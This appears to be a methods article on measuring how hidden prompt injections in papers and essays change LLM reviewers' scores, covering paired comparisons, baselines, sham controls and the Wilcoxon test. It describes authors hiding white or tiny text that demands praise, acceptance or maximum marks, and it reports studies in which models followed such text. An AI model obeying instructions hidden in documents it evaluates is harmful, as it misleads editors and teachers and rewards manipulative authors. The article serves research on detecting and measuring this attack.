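# Measuring how much hidden text changes an LLM's scores: paired comparisons and the statistical tests that fit them

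## What is measured when a hidden instruction changes a model's score?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Reviewers and teachers now give LLMs a paper or an essay and ask for a score. The model receives the request and the document as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish them, so an author can try to influence the score by placing an instruction in the document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the instruction is in white letters on a white page, or in very small type, a human reader will miss it but the model can still receive it.

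The practice came to public attention on 1 July 2025, when Nikkei Asia reported it in manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) counted 18 manuscripts, one more than Nikkei Asia. Most of the instructions demanded a positive review or a recommendation to accept. In searches that week, Lin found none in published, peer-reviewed papers. By November 2026 there was at least one, in a biomechanics journal paper described in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). The publisher retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

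In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran roughly 40,000 grading trials on student and research papers. Hidden instructions raised the scores from GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average, but had little or no effect on scores from most of the newer models tested.

Experiments on hidden instructions compare two versions of each document. The clean version has no inserted text, and its score is the baseline. The injected version is the same document with only the hidden instruction added. The difference between the two scores may not be due entirely to the instruction, because a model can score the same document differently from one run to the next.

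### How a model arrives at a score

A scoring request consists of the document's text and a rubric prompt, which sets out the criteria, the scale and the answer format. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) used a rubric based on the review form of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It required strengths, weaknesses and an overall rating of 1 (strong reject), 3 (reject), 5 (borderline reject), 6 (borderline accept), 8 (accept) or 10 (strong accept). In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) asked for only two lines: a score out of ten and a verdict.

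The model answers in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the probabilities for the score are 50% for a 6, 30% for a 7 and 20% for an 8. Software that samples from these probabilities will return a 6 in half of all runs, where a run is one scoring of one version by one model.

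A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so at 0.5 the chance of a 6 rises to about 66% and that of an 8 falls to about 11%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. When the model writes a review before the score, random choices in the review can also affect the score, since one different word near the start can lead to a different criticism and then a different number.

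A score is therefore one draw from a distribution. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a judging trial as a random mapping from an input to an output, and measures how much the outputs vary. Two OpenAI models chose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict on the task. The rate varied widely between tasks, with a median of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and a maximum of 56%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of this variation may come from order. *Rating Roulette* (2025) repeated each judgment three times. On a set of questions called MT-Bench, the most self-consistent model gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

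None of this measures whether the scores are correct. A model could give an essay the same undeserved 9 on every run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which treats LLM essay scorers as psychologists treat human raters, therefore defines dependability as consistency, separate from correctness.

### The effect on one document

The expected score of a version is the average that an endless series of runs would give. The effect of the hidden instruction on document i is the difference between two such averages:

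effectᵢ = E[injected scoreᵢ] − E[clean scoreᵢ]

where E stands for the expected value, with the model, rubric and temperature held fixed. Nobody observes this quantity. What an experiment with one run per version records is the score difference, one injected score minus one clean score, and that equals the effect plus whatever chance contributed to both runs.

The observed change in score can differ greatly from the instruction's effect. Suppose a document scores 6 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, and adding the instruction leaves those probabilities unchanged. The two scores will still differ in 48% of experiments (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), with increases and decreases equally likely. Across a hundred such documents, about 48 scores would change even though the instruction had no effect on any of them. The difference between two independent scores is also noisier than either score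 alone. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

Defining the effect by expected scores is a choice. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), most work takes either the likeliest score token or a sampled one as the model's judgment, but the mean of the whole distribution performed better in its tests. *TrustJudge* (2025) criticizes using the likeliest score because very different distributions can share it. In the example above, an instruction that changed the probabilities from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 would raise the expected score from 6.7 to 6.9 but leave the likeliest score at 6, so anyone who looked only at the likeliest score would record no effect. The likeliest score can also exaggerate a small effect. If a document has a 51% chance of a 6 and a 49% chance of a 7, shifting two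 percentage points from 6 to 7 raises the likeliest score by a whole point but the expected score by only 0.02. Temperature also changes the distribution, so two experimenters who use the same model and the same papers at different temperatures are, strictly, estimating different effects.

The effect has the subscript i because it can differ between documents. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) includes a test on 100 ninth-grade essays, which GPT-4.1 graded with and without an instruction to award the maximum score. The average gain was 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, but gains for individual essays ranged from 2 to 16 points. Some of that spread may be run-to-run noise, and essays already near the maximum score had little room to rise.

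### Four ways to sum up many documents

Researchers condense hundreds of score differences into one or two headline numbers, and they do not all choose the same ones.

The simplest measure is the mean shift in score. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers and found that a general hidden request for praise raised the average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21. But increases and decreases cancel out in a mean. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the review system with the smallest mean shift under injection also had widely scattered changes, with standard deviations of 2.46 and 1.85 points under two scoring methods.

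Counting the share of scores that changed prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out, but it also counts noise. Theocharopoulos and colleagues hid an instruction to reject in 484 accepted papers, in four languages. The English version cut the mean score by 6.16 points. The Arabic version changed it by only 0.05, with a median change of zero, but 37.0% of papers still got a different result, with 19.8% treated more harshly and, by subtraction, 17.2% more leniently. (Their formula counts changed decisions, although the results table labels the column as score changes.) The Arabic text may have helped some papers and hurt others, or many results might have changed anyway if the model had reviewed the same papers again without it. The experiment used one run per version, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

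Editors care more about verdicts, and a third group of studies reports flips, which are changes in verdict such as from reject to accept. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) gave 180 medical manuscripts to four models, each time hiding an instruction that opposed the model's first recommendation. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%). A flip rate doesn't measure how far the model's underlying assessment moved, and a small shift is enough to change the recommendation for a borderline paper.

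The share of papers that cross an acceptance threshold is a narrower measure, since it counts only changes in one direction past one cutoff. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked at papers whose clean score was below 8. For GPT-5.4 on NeurIPS 2022 papers, 13.0% of these scores rose, but only 0.3% reached 8 or more, so the choice of measure greatly affects how large the effect appears. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, found the same divergence in simulated medical review. Under a strict prompt, the hidden text raised GPT-4o mini's scores significantly, but its acceptance rate stayed near 0% because the model recommended minor revision for every manuscript.

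The share of papers that cross a threshold also depends on the denominator. Theocharopoulos and colleagues report that the English instruction moved 52.5% of papers from accept to non-accept, and they describe this as more than half of the papers the model first rated acceptable. But their formula divides by all 484 papers, including those the model never accepted. If the model accepted only a little over half of the papers at first, the instruction reversed nearly every acceptance.

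Keuper reports another measure, the overall acceptance rate before and after, which rose from 54% to 100% for GPT-5-mini. Zhu and colleagues found a 0.35-point shift with the same model. The experiments used different papers, rubrics and instructions, so the choice of measure explains only part of the contrast, but measures can disagree even on identical data, as the invented scores below show. Six papers receive a clean score and then a score with each of two hidden instructions, A and B. A score of 6 or more means acceptance.

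| Paper | Clean score | Score with A | Difference | Score with B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | +1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | +1 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | +3 | 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | +2 | 7 | −1 |

| Measure | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | +1.33 | 0 |
| Scores changed | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Verdicts flipped | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
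| Rejected papers that reached acceptance | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The mean shift is large for A and zero for B, but A changes no verdicts and B reverses half of them. The share of changed scores is the same for both. The acceptance rate would understate B's effect, since it rises from two papers to three although three verdicts changed. B's differences, a point up or down, are also what run-to-run noise would look like.

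### Telling an effect from chance

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the hidden instruction does not alter the scores and all differences come from chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. With instruction A, four scores changed and all four rose. If the instruction had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a rise or a fall, and the probability of all four going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of the effect. For example, across the three newer model families that Wanjura and colleagues tested, hidden instructions raised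 scores by 2.6 percentage points, a statistically significant increase that they consider negligible for most grading.

The standard error estimates how much the mean shift would vary if somebody repeated the experiment on other papers of the same kind. It equals the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of papers. For A, this is 1.21 divided by √6, or about 0.49. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error by a method that would capture the true mean effect in 95% of repeated experiments. For A, the usual method gives a range from about 0.06 to 2.6 points.

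That range excludes zero, while the calculation using only the directions of the differences found nothing significant in the same six papers. The interval also uses the sizes of the differences. It is valid only if the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which six papers are far too few to check, and if their sizes are meaningful. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps in the numbers represent equal steps in the thing measured, whereas an ordinal scale gives only an order.

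Review scores are ordinal at best. On the ICLR scale, a move from strong reject to reject adds two points and a move from borderline reject to borderline accept adds one, yet only the second changes the recommendation from reject to accept. In a mean shift, the first move counts twice as much as the second. Researchers who turn verdicts into numbers also decide how much each change counts. Theocharopoulos and colleagues code both borderline labels as 0, so a move from borderline reject to borderline accept registers as no change.

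## Why compare each document with itself, and what must stay the same?

Papers differ in quality, and their scores often differ by more than a hidden instruction would change them. If an experimenter scores a hundred clean papers and a hundred other papers that contain an instruction, the effect of the instruction is mixed with every other difference between the two sets. Using manuscripts whose authors really hid instructions would be worse, because those authors may write weaker or stronger papers than other people.

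Scoring each document in both versions removes these differences. A model can do this more easily than a human reviewer, who would remember the paper the second time, but only if nothing carries over between runs. In *Publish to Perish*, a study of hidden instructions and commercial chatbots, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) turned off shared memory and started a new conversation for every review in their main experiments.

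### What pairing does to the standard error

Let c be the amount by which a document's clean score differs from the average clean score, and let i be the same for its injected score. The document's score difference then differs from the average difference by i − c, and (i − c)² = i² + c² − 2ic. Averaging over all documents gives

Var(injected − clean) = Var(injected) + Var(clean) − 2 Cov(injected, clean)

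The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance is the average of i × c, and it is positive when documents that score well in one version tend to score well in the other. The covariance equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by both standard deviations.

Suppose 100 documents are each scored in a clean and an injected version, scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 in each version, and the correlation between the paired scores is 0.7. Each variance is 1.44, and the covariance is 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.008. The variance of the differences is therefore 1.44 + 1.44 − 2 × 1.008 = 0.864, and the standard error of the mean difference is √(0.864/100), or about 0.093. If the clean and injected scores came from two separate sets of 100 documents, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be √(2.88/100), or about 0.170.

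If the observed mean shift is 0.25 points, the paired 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.43 and excludes zero. The unpaired interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.58 and includes it. The unpaired design would need about 333 documents in each group to match the paired precision. An experimenter who scores the same 100 documents in both versions but uses the unpaired formula also gets a standard error of 0.170, losing the precision gained by pairing.

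Pairing cancels the differences between documents but not run-to-run noise. If the instruction in the example adds the same amount to every document's expected score, the covariance of 1.008 is the part of the variance that comes from the documents, and the other 0.432 is noise. Subtracting one score from the other removes the document part but keeps the noise of both runs, so the variance of the differences is 2 × 0.432 = 0.864. Real instructions affect some documents more than others, which adds to the spread. The score differences alone don't show how much of their spread is noise, so the experimenter also needs to rerun the clean documents.

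The gain from pairing also depends on the correlation between the original and injected scores, and a very strong instruction can eliminate that gain. If the model gives every injected version a 10, the injected scores have no spread, so the covariance is zero. Both formulas then give a standard error of 0.12 and pairing adds no precision, though an effect that large is easy to detect without it.

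Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the general case for paired analysis. Miller's starting point is that tests of language models are experiments, although researchers often publish their results without error bars. The paper treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and splits each score into an expected value for that question and random noise. When two models answer the same questions, the noise in their answers is independent, so any covariance comes from agreement about which questions are easy and which are hard. Miller expects some agreement even between unrelated models, and so calls the gain from pairing a "free" reduction in variance. If both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by half. (The paper prints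 a third, but its own formula gives half.)

Miller mostly compares two models, but the same algebra applies when one model scores two versions of a document. The two scores are probably more correlated in that case, because the same model is processing nearly the same text, but they may not be if the hidden instruction overrides the model's assessment.

Miller also recommends publishing the correlation along with the difference, its standard error and its confidence interval. With the correlation, a reader can work out the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

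SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

In the example above, each version has a standard error of 0.12, and the formula gives 0.093. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper reports only the two means and their standard deviations. Two acceptance rates are also not enough for a paired test. If acceptance among 1,000 papers rises from 14% to 17%, 30 papers could have gained acceptance and none lost it, or 170 could have gained it and 140 lost it. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for verdicts, requires both counts.

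### What goes wrong without a baseline

Collu and colleagues began with a small test. They took two papers that ICLR had rejected and added an instruction that other authors had hidden in arXiv manuscripts, which demanded a positive review with no negatives. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for strengths, weaknesses and a rating from 1 to 10, five times for each version. One paper averaged 8.3 without the instruction and 8.7 with it, and the other averaged 8 both times. Without the clean versions for comparison, such high ratings for rejected papers could have looked like an effect of the hidden text. The reviews also listed weaknesses with or without the instruction, and the researchers concluded that nobody could claim it was effective.

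That conclusion is fair, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. With five runs per version, a gap of 0.4 on one paper could be noise or a real effect. A later test in the same study used the same two papers, all five instructions found in arXiv manuscripts, and four reviewing prompts, with ten runs of each combination. It again found no measurable effect (p = 0.83).

In *ChatGPT*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had three models review clean and injected versions of 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, ten accepted and ten rejected, but they report scores only for the injected versions. Most of the recommendations were "weak accept", and two of the models mostly gave ratings between 6 and 8. The researchers attribute this leniency to the hidden text. They may be right, but ICLR had accepted half of these papers, and GPT-4o's ratings of about 8 for rejected papers show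 that a model can be lenient without any encouragement. The reviewing prompt asked the models to be strict, but only the clean scores could show how strict they would have been without the hidden text.

### What has to match

Anything besides the hidden text that differs between the two scorings can affect the score difference. The model is the hardest thing to hold constant, because companies update the models behind their services, sometimes without announcing it. Li and colleagues list a dated release for each of their 12 models, such as GPT-5.4 of 5 March 2026, so that others can request the same one. They still warn that provider updates may change the numbers, even at temperature zero. If an experimenter scores the clean versions in March and the injected versions in June, the differences will include the effects of any changes the company made in between.

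Models differ enough for this to matter. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B rated NeurIPS 2022 papers an average of 2.43 points higher than human reviewers, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them lower than the humans. An update to one model will usually change its scores by less than that, but the effects under study are often only a few tenths of a point. Scoring the two versions of each document close together in time and in random order means that an update in the middle of the experiment affects both versions about equally.

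The reviewing prompt must also stay the same. Collu and colleagues asked researchers at European universities how they would request a review from an LLM, and used the four prompts they received. OpenAI's o3 model gave the same two clean papers an average of 6.80 under one prompt and 6.15 under another. Changing the prompt between the clean and injected runs could produce a 0.65-point difference without any hidden instruction.

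Keeping the prompt fixed also limits what the result applies to. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* used a simple grading prompt with no protection against inserted instructions, and notes that a prompt can include rules for ignoring commands inside the essay. The large gains in that experiment were measured with the unprotected prompt. Testing whether protection works requires scoring both versions of each essay with the unprotected prompt and again with a protected one.

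Apart from the hidden text, the document itself must also stay the same. Two parsers, the programs that extract text from files such as PDFs, can extract different text from the same file. Keuper converted every paper with one tool and then placed the inserted text in front of the converted text, so nothing else in the document could change. Experimenters who edit the PDF have more to check. If they compile the injected version from the paper's source files, they should compile the clean version from the same files, since the published PDF may contain corrections or a different layout. Li and colleagues hid their instruction with a specially altered font, so their injected PDFs contain a modified font as well as extra text.

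Long documents also raise the problem of truncation. *Beyond Imitation* describes an earlier review system that cuts long papers to fit the model's input limit. If the inserted text is at the start, it pushes a few more sentences of the paper past the cut, and the clean and injected versions no longer contain the same paper. If it is at the end, the system may cut the instruction, and the experiment then compares two identical inputs.

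The clean version must not contain hidden text of its own. Before using 26 rejected papers in their main experiment, Collu and colleagues checked that none already contained hidden instructions.

### Whether the text reached the model

A score difference of zero may mean that the hidden instruction had no effect on the model, or that the model never received it. In a test separate from the main experiment, Keuper put text into a PDF in ordinary black type, in white, and in a size too small to read, then checked what five tools extracted. All five extracted the black text. ChatGPT, the PDF library PyMuPDF and the commercial parser Mistral OCR also extracted both kinds of hidden text. Google's Gemini web service and Mistral OCR working from an image of the page did not. Software that works from an image cannot detect white text on a white background.

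Keuper's main experiment added the instruction after parsing, so it measures how models respond to an instruction they have definitely received. Text that an author hides in a PDF has to get through parsing before it can influence the model. If a service drops the hidden text, the effect is zero, however easily the instruction would have swayed the model.

An experimenter who runs the parser can check that it extracted the hidden text by searching its output for the inserted words. Web services don't show that output, so researchers ask the model. Collu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether there was a hidden instruction at the end of the conclusions, and it answered yes. This is weak evidence, because a leading question can get a yes even when there is no hidden text. Asking the same question about the clean version would test for this. Keuper instead asked about the content of the uploaded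 PDF, which is harder to guess.

The two studies got different results for Gemini. In Keuper's test, Gemini's web service did not pick up hidden text, but when Collu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a certain word appeared in the PDF, it answered yes. They also have stronger evidence. One of their hidden instructions asked for Cyrillic letters in place of two Latin ones, and 63% of Gemini's reviews made the substitution. Ordinary English reviews don't contain Cyrillic letters, so the hidden text must have got through. The service may have changed between the two studies, or the ways of hiding the text may have differed, so an experimenter can't rely on somebody else's parser check.

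### Invalid outputs

The model's answer must also be a score on the scale it was given. Keuper gave ten models 1,000 random submissions to ICLR 2024, its rating scale, and a reminder that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers. Each model reviewed each paper with no inserted text (the neutral condition), with a positive text that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and with a negative text that did the opposite. The table gives the share of ratings that were not on the scale (most often a 4) and the share of papers rated 6, 8 or 10, which count as acceptance. The human reviewers' acceptance rate was 43%.

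| Model | Invalid ratings | Accepted, no inserted text | Accepted, positive text | Accepted, negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 7% | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | 98% | 99% | 47% |
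| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 70% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

More than half of the ratings from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek were numbers that the form doesn't allow. These models hardly responded to either text, so they would look like the most secure reviewers in the group if the invalid ratings weren't reported. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make models easier to manipulate. On that view, these three ignored the hidden instruction much as they ignored the rating scale.

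The measure itself may also be at fault. Keuper divides the accepting ratings by all ratings, so an invalid rating appears to count against acceptance whatever its size. If a model raised a paper's rating from 4 to an invalid 7, the acceptance rate would then not reflect the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's results complicate both explanations, because 56% of its ratings were invalid, yet the negative text still cut its acceptance rate by about half.

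How researchers handle a pair with a missing or invalid score affects the result. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested 15 inserted texts on 13 models, which rated papers on seven criteria for a total of up to 35 points. They formally define a refusal or an unreadable answer as a failed manipulation and set the injected score equal to the clean one. That makes sense for a security test, because an unusable review doesn't help the paper's author, but it biases the estimated effect on scores towards zero. If an instruction raises every valid score by 2 points but makes 30% of the answers unreadable, the recorded mean shift is 1.4.

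Their paper does not seem to apply this rule throughout. In a worked example, Gemini 2.5 Flash refuses to score a document, and the paper labels the result 0 out of 35, a strong reject. The commercial models received 50 papers each, but the reported rises in acceptance for Gemini 2.5 Pro include 13.04%, 8.70% and 4.35%, which match 6, 4 and 2 papers out of 46. Four papers are probably missing from those calculations.

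Dropping incomplete pairs is also risky, because the documents that lead a model to refuse may be unusual. A refusal that happens only with the injected version is itself an effect of the inserted text. The safest course is to report the number of invalid answers for each version, repeat the analysis under more than one rule for handling them, and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Ceiling effects

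A baseline near the top of the scale leaves little room for an increase. In Keuper's experiment, four models accepted between 94% and 99% of the papers with no inserted text, so the positive text could add only a few percentage points. Mistral Medium's acceptance rate rose only from 99% to 100%, but that small change doesn't show that the model resists inserted text, since the negative text lowered the rate from 99% to 0%.

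The negative text therefore reveals a susceptibility that the ceiling hid. It doesn't measure how far the positive text would have raised scores without the ceiling, since a model might follow a request for harshness more readily than a request for praise. GPT-5-mini is more informative here because its baseline was 54%, which left room to move either way, and it reached both ends of the scale.

Acceptance rates reach their maximum before scores do. A paper whose score rises from 6 to 10 was already accepted at 6, so the change appears only in the individual ratings.

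Collu and colleagues used rejected papers to leave room for scores to rise, but GPT-4o still gave the clean versions of their 26 papers an average of 7.93. A different instruction, which asked for the highest possible scores, raised the average to 9.79, so a ceiling can't fully explain why the instruction in their opening test did so little. The room available depends on the model's own clean scores, which a short pilot run will show. Sahoo and colleagues included 30 blank conference templates, which contain formatting advice and no research. These should score near the bottom, though an effect on an empty template may not carry over to a real paper.

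Another approach is to analyse only the documents whose scores have room to rise, as Li and colleagues did with papers whose clean score was below 8. GPT-5.4-mini gave clean scores below 8 to at least 99% of the papers at each of three conferences. Between 8% and 22% of those scores rose, and none reached 8. The model's resistance is not a ceiling effect, because nearly all of its scores had room to rise.

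For Llama 3.3 70B, only 2.7% of the ICLR 2025 papers qualified, or about eight papers. The instruction raised the scores of three of them, which the results table reports as 37.5%. The table lists this percentage beside the other model's, but that one covers nearly all the papers, while this one covers only the few that received low scores from a model that usually gives high ones. Selecting documents by a noisy first score also causes regression to the mean, which can look like an effect of the instruction.

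### Sham versions

An injected version contains an instruction, and it also contains more text than the clean version. The score might change because of what the text says, or because there is an irrelevant passage in the paper, whatever it says. A sham version can separate these explanations. It is the same document with neutral text of similar length, in the same place and added by the same method. The score difference then splits into two parts:

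injected − clean = (injected − sham) + (sham − clean)

The first part is the effect of the instruction's content, and the second is the effect of adding any text at all.

Sahoo and colleagues tested 15 very different inserted texts. Some were disguised commands, and others were invented endorsements from experts or fictitious praise from earlier reviewers. For Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, many of the texts raised the average score by almost exactly the same amount, about 7.21 points out of 35. For 11 of the 15, the rise in the acceptance rate was also identical, at 35.35%. The researchers believe the model's reasoning collapsed and it fell back on a fixed accepting score without processing what the text said.

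That would explain the numbers, but so would other things. The model may have recognised each text as favourable to the paper and given the same high score every time. Or the injected files may have gone through a processing step that the clean files skipped, which would make every inserted text appear to have the same effect. A sham insertion of neutral text would help separate these explanations. If neutral text also raised the score by 7.21 points, the cause would be the presence of extra text or the way the researchers added it, not its content. If neutral text changed nothing, the content must matter, even though the model hardly distinguishes one favourable text from another.

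A sham would also help interpret decreases. In the same study, a fictitious record of praise lowered the average score from Falcon 3 10B by 4.07 points. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that some models treat unverifiable claims as noise that makes the paper look worse. If so, an unrelated sentence might lower the score too.

Collu and colleagues have a similar open question about length. They tested five instructions from arXiv manuscripts, which had no measurable effect, and a much longer one of 155 words from an earlier study, which raised scores. They suspect that the length of this instruction confused the model. Adding 155 words of neutral text to the same papers would test that.

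None of these experiments included a sham, and neither did those of Keuper or Li and colleagues. Keuper's neutral condition adds nothing, so it is a clean baseline. Researchers working on related problems have used shams, and the results justify the extra runs.

The closest example is *Extended to Reality (2026)*, which studies instructions written on objects in three-dimensional scenes. GPT-4o mini judged how plausible 150 images looked when an object carried an instruction, neutral text of the same length, or no text. Images with the instruction and images with neutral text received similar scores, with a mean difference of 2.69 on a measure where typical values were in the sixties. Both scored higher than images with no text. If the instruction had been compared only with no text, the effect of having any writing on the object would have looked like an effect of the instruction.

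*Quality Without Usefulness (2026)* gave two LLM judges no explanation, a real explanation or a placebo explanation to help with a task. Accuracy was 45.0% with none, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and the differences were not statistically significant. The judges' average confidence rose from 3.81 with none to 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.90 with the placebo, so an explanation with no real content produced most of the small rise.

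*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems (2026)* examines how adding worked examples to a prompt changes a model's internal state. Examples also make the prompt longer, so the study measured the change caused by random text of the same length and subtracted it. The remaining change correlated positively with the examples' effect on performance, although the theory being tested predicted a negative correlation. The paper argues that this control should be standard because the effects of length and content cannot be separated without it.

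Matching the length takes some care. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words (2026)* replaced a model's earlier replies in a conversation with neutral text, first in a short form and then repeated until it had as many words as the original. All but one of the 1,251 replacements matched exactly, and the exception replaced a reply that had no words. But models process tokens, and two passages of 155 words can differ considerably in token count, especially if one contains symbols or is in another language. The study also fixed its list of 300 cases before looking at any length-matched results, and reports that 264 produced valid outcomes. Fixing the list in advance prevents researchers from choosing cases in which the control happens to work well.

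Neutral text may still change the score. A stray sentence about the weather in the middle of a proof could make a paper seem careless, and the sham would then score below the clean version. The instruction would look stronger than it is when compared with that sham. Using several neutral texts shows whether the choice of text matters, and keeping the clean version in the experiment shows whether the sham changed the score.

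Which comparison to report depends on the question. An editor who wants to know how much hidden text distorts scores should use the injected score minus the clean score, which counts the whole distortion, whether it comes from what the text says or from its mere presence. Someone who wants to know whether models follow hidden instructions needs the injected score minus the sham score.

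## How does the Wilcoxon signed-rank test work on paired scores?

Once an experimenter has a clean and an injected score for every document, a test can show whether the differences lean in one direction more than chance would explain. Counting rises and falls ignores their size, while a confidence interval for the mean treats every point on the scale as equal. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise between these methods that ranks the differences by size and uses the ranks.

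*Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (Wilcoxon, 1945) introduced both this test and the rank-sum test, which compares two unrelated groups. Both are named after Wilcoxon, which causes mistakes. In the statistics language R, the function wilcox.test runs both, and it runs the rank-sum test unless the user sets "paired" to true. An experimenter who forgets the setting loses the benefit of pairing.

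### The calculation on ten papers

The steps are:

1. Subtract each document's clean score from its injected score.
2. Set aside the zero differences.
3. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest. Differences of equal size share the average of the ranks they occupy.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences, and separately those of the negative ones.
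5. Work out how often chance alone would make the two sums at least this unequal.

The table shows the first three steps for ten invented papers, scored on the ICLR scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The last two columns repeat those steps with the six scale values renumbered 1 to 6.

| Paper | Clean | Injected | Difference | Rank | Difference, renumbered | Rank, renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
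| 1 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 2 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | +2 | 5 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 2 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | +2 | 5 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 5 | +1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 8 | +3 | 7 | +2 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

On the original scale, seven differences are not zero. Three have size 1 and share ranks 1 to 3, so each gets the average rank, 2. Three have size 2 and share ranks 4 to 6, so each gets rank 5. The largest gets rank 7. The positive ranks add up to 26, and the single negative rank is 2.

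If the instruction had no effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, so the seven differences would have 2⁷, or 128, equally likely patterns of signs. The negative sum is 2 or less in only four of them: the one with no negative differences, and the three in which the only negative difference has size 1. The positive sum is that small in another four. The two-sided p-value is 8/128, or 0.0625, which is not significant even though the mean shift is a full point.

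A one-sided test counts only the four patterns that favour an increase, so its p-value is 0.031. Choosing the one-sided test after seeing which way the scores moved amounts to running a two-sided test and halving its p-value.

With so few differences, and so many of the same size, the p-value can take only a few values. For these seven sizes, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016, when all the signs agree, and the next is 0.0625. Rejecting the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05 would therefore produce a false positive only 1.6% of the time, and a single small fall is enough to prevent significance. With five non-zero differences, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test needs at least six to reach significance, however many documents the experimenter scored.

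### The numbers on the labels matter

The signed-rank test ranks the differences between paired scores, and those differences depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. This is a weakness for ordinal scores, even though textbooks often recommend the test for them because it works with ranks.

In the renumbered columns, the one fall (from borderline accept to borderline reject) ties with five rises for an average rank of 3.5. The negative sum is 3.5 and the positive sum is 24.5. Seven of the 128 possible sign patterns have a negative sum of 3.5 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 14/128, or 0.109. The model's verdicts are the same as before, and only the numbers assigned to the categories have changed.

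Neither numbering is obviously right. An editor who thinks the step from borderline reject to borderline accept matters most might number the categories 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. The fall then outranks three of the rises, and the p-value is 20/128, or 0.156. The signed-rank test makes sense only if the scale orders the gaps between scores as well as the scores themselves, so that we can tell whether a move from 6 to 8 is larger than a move from 5 to 6.

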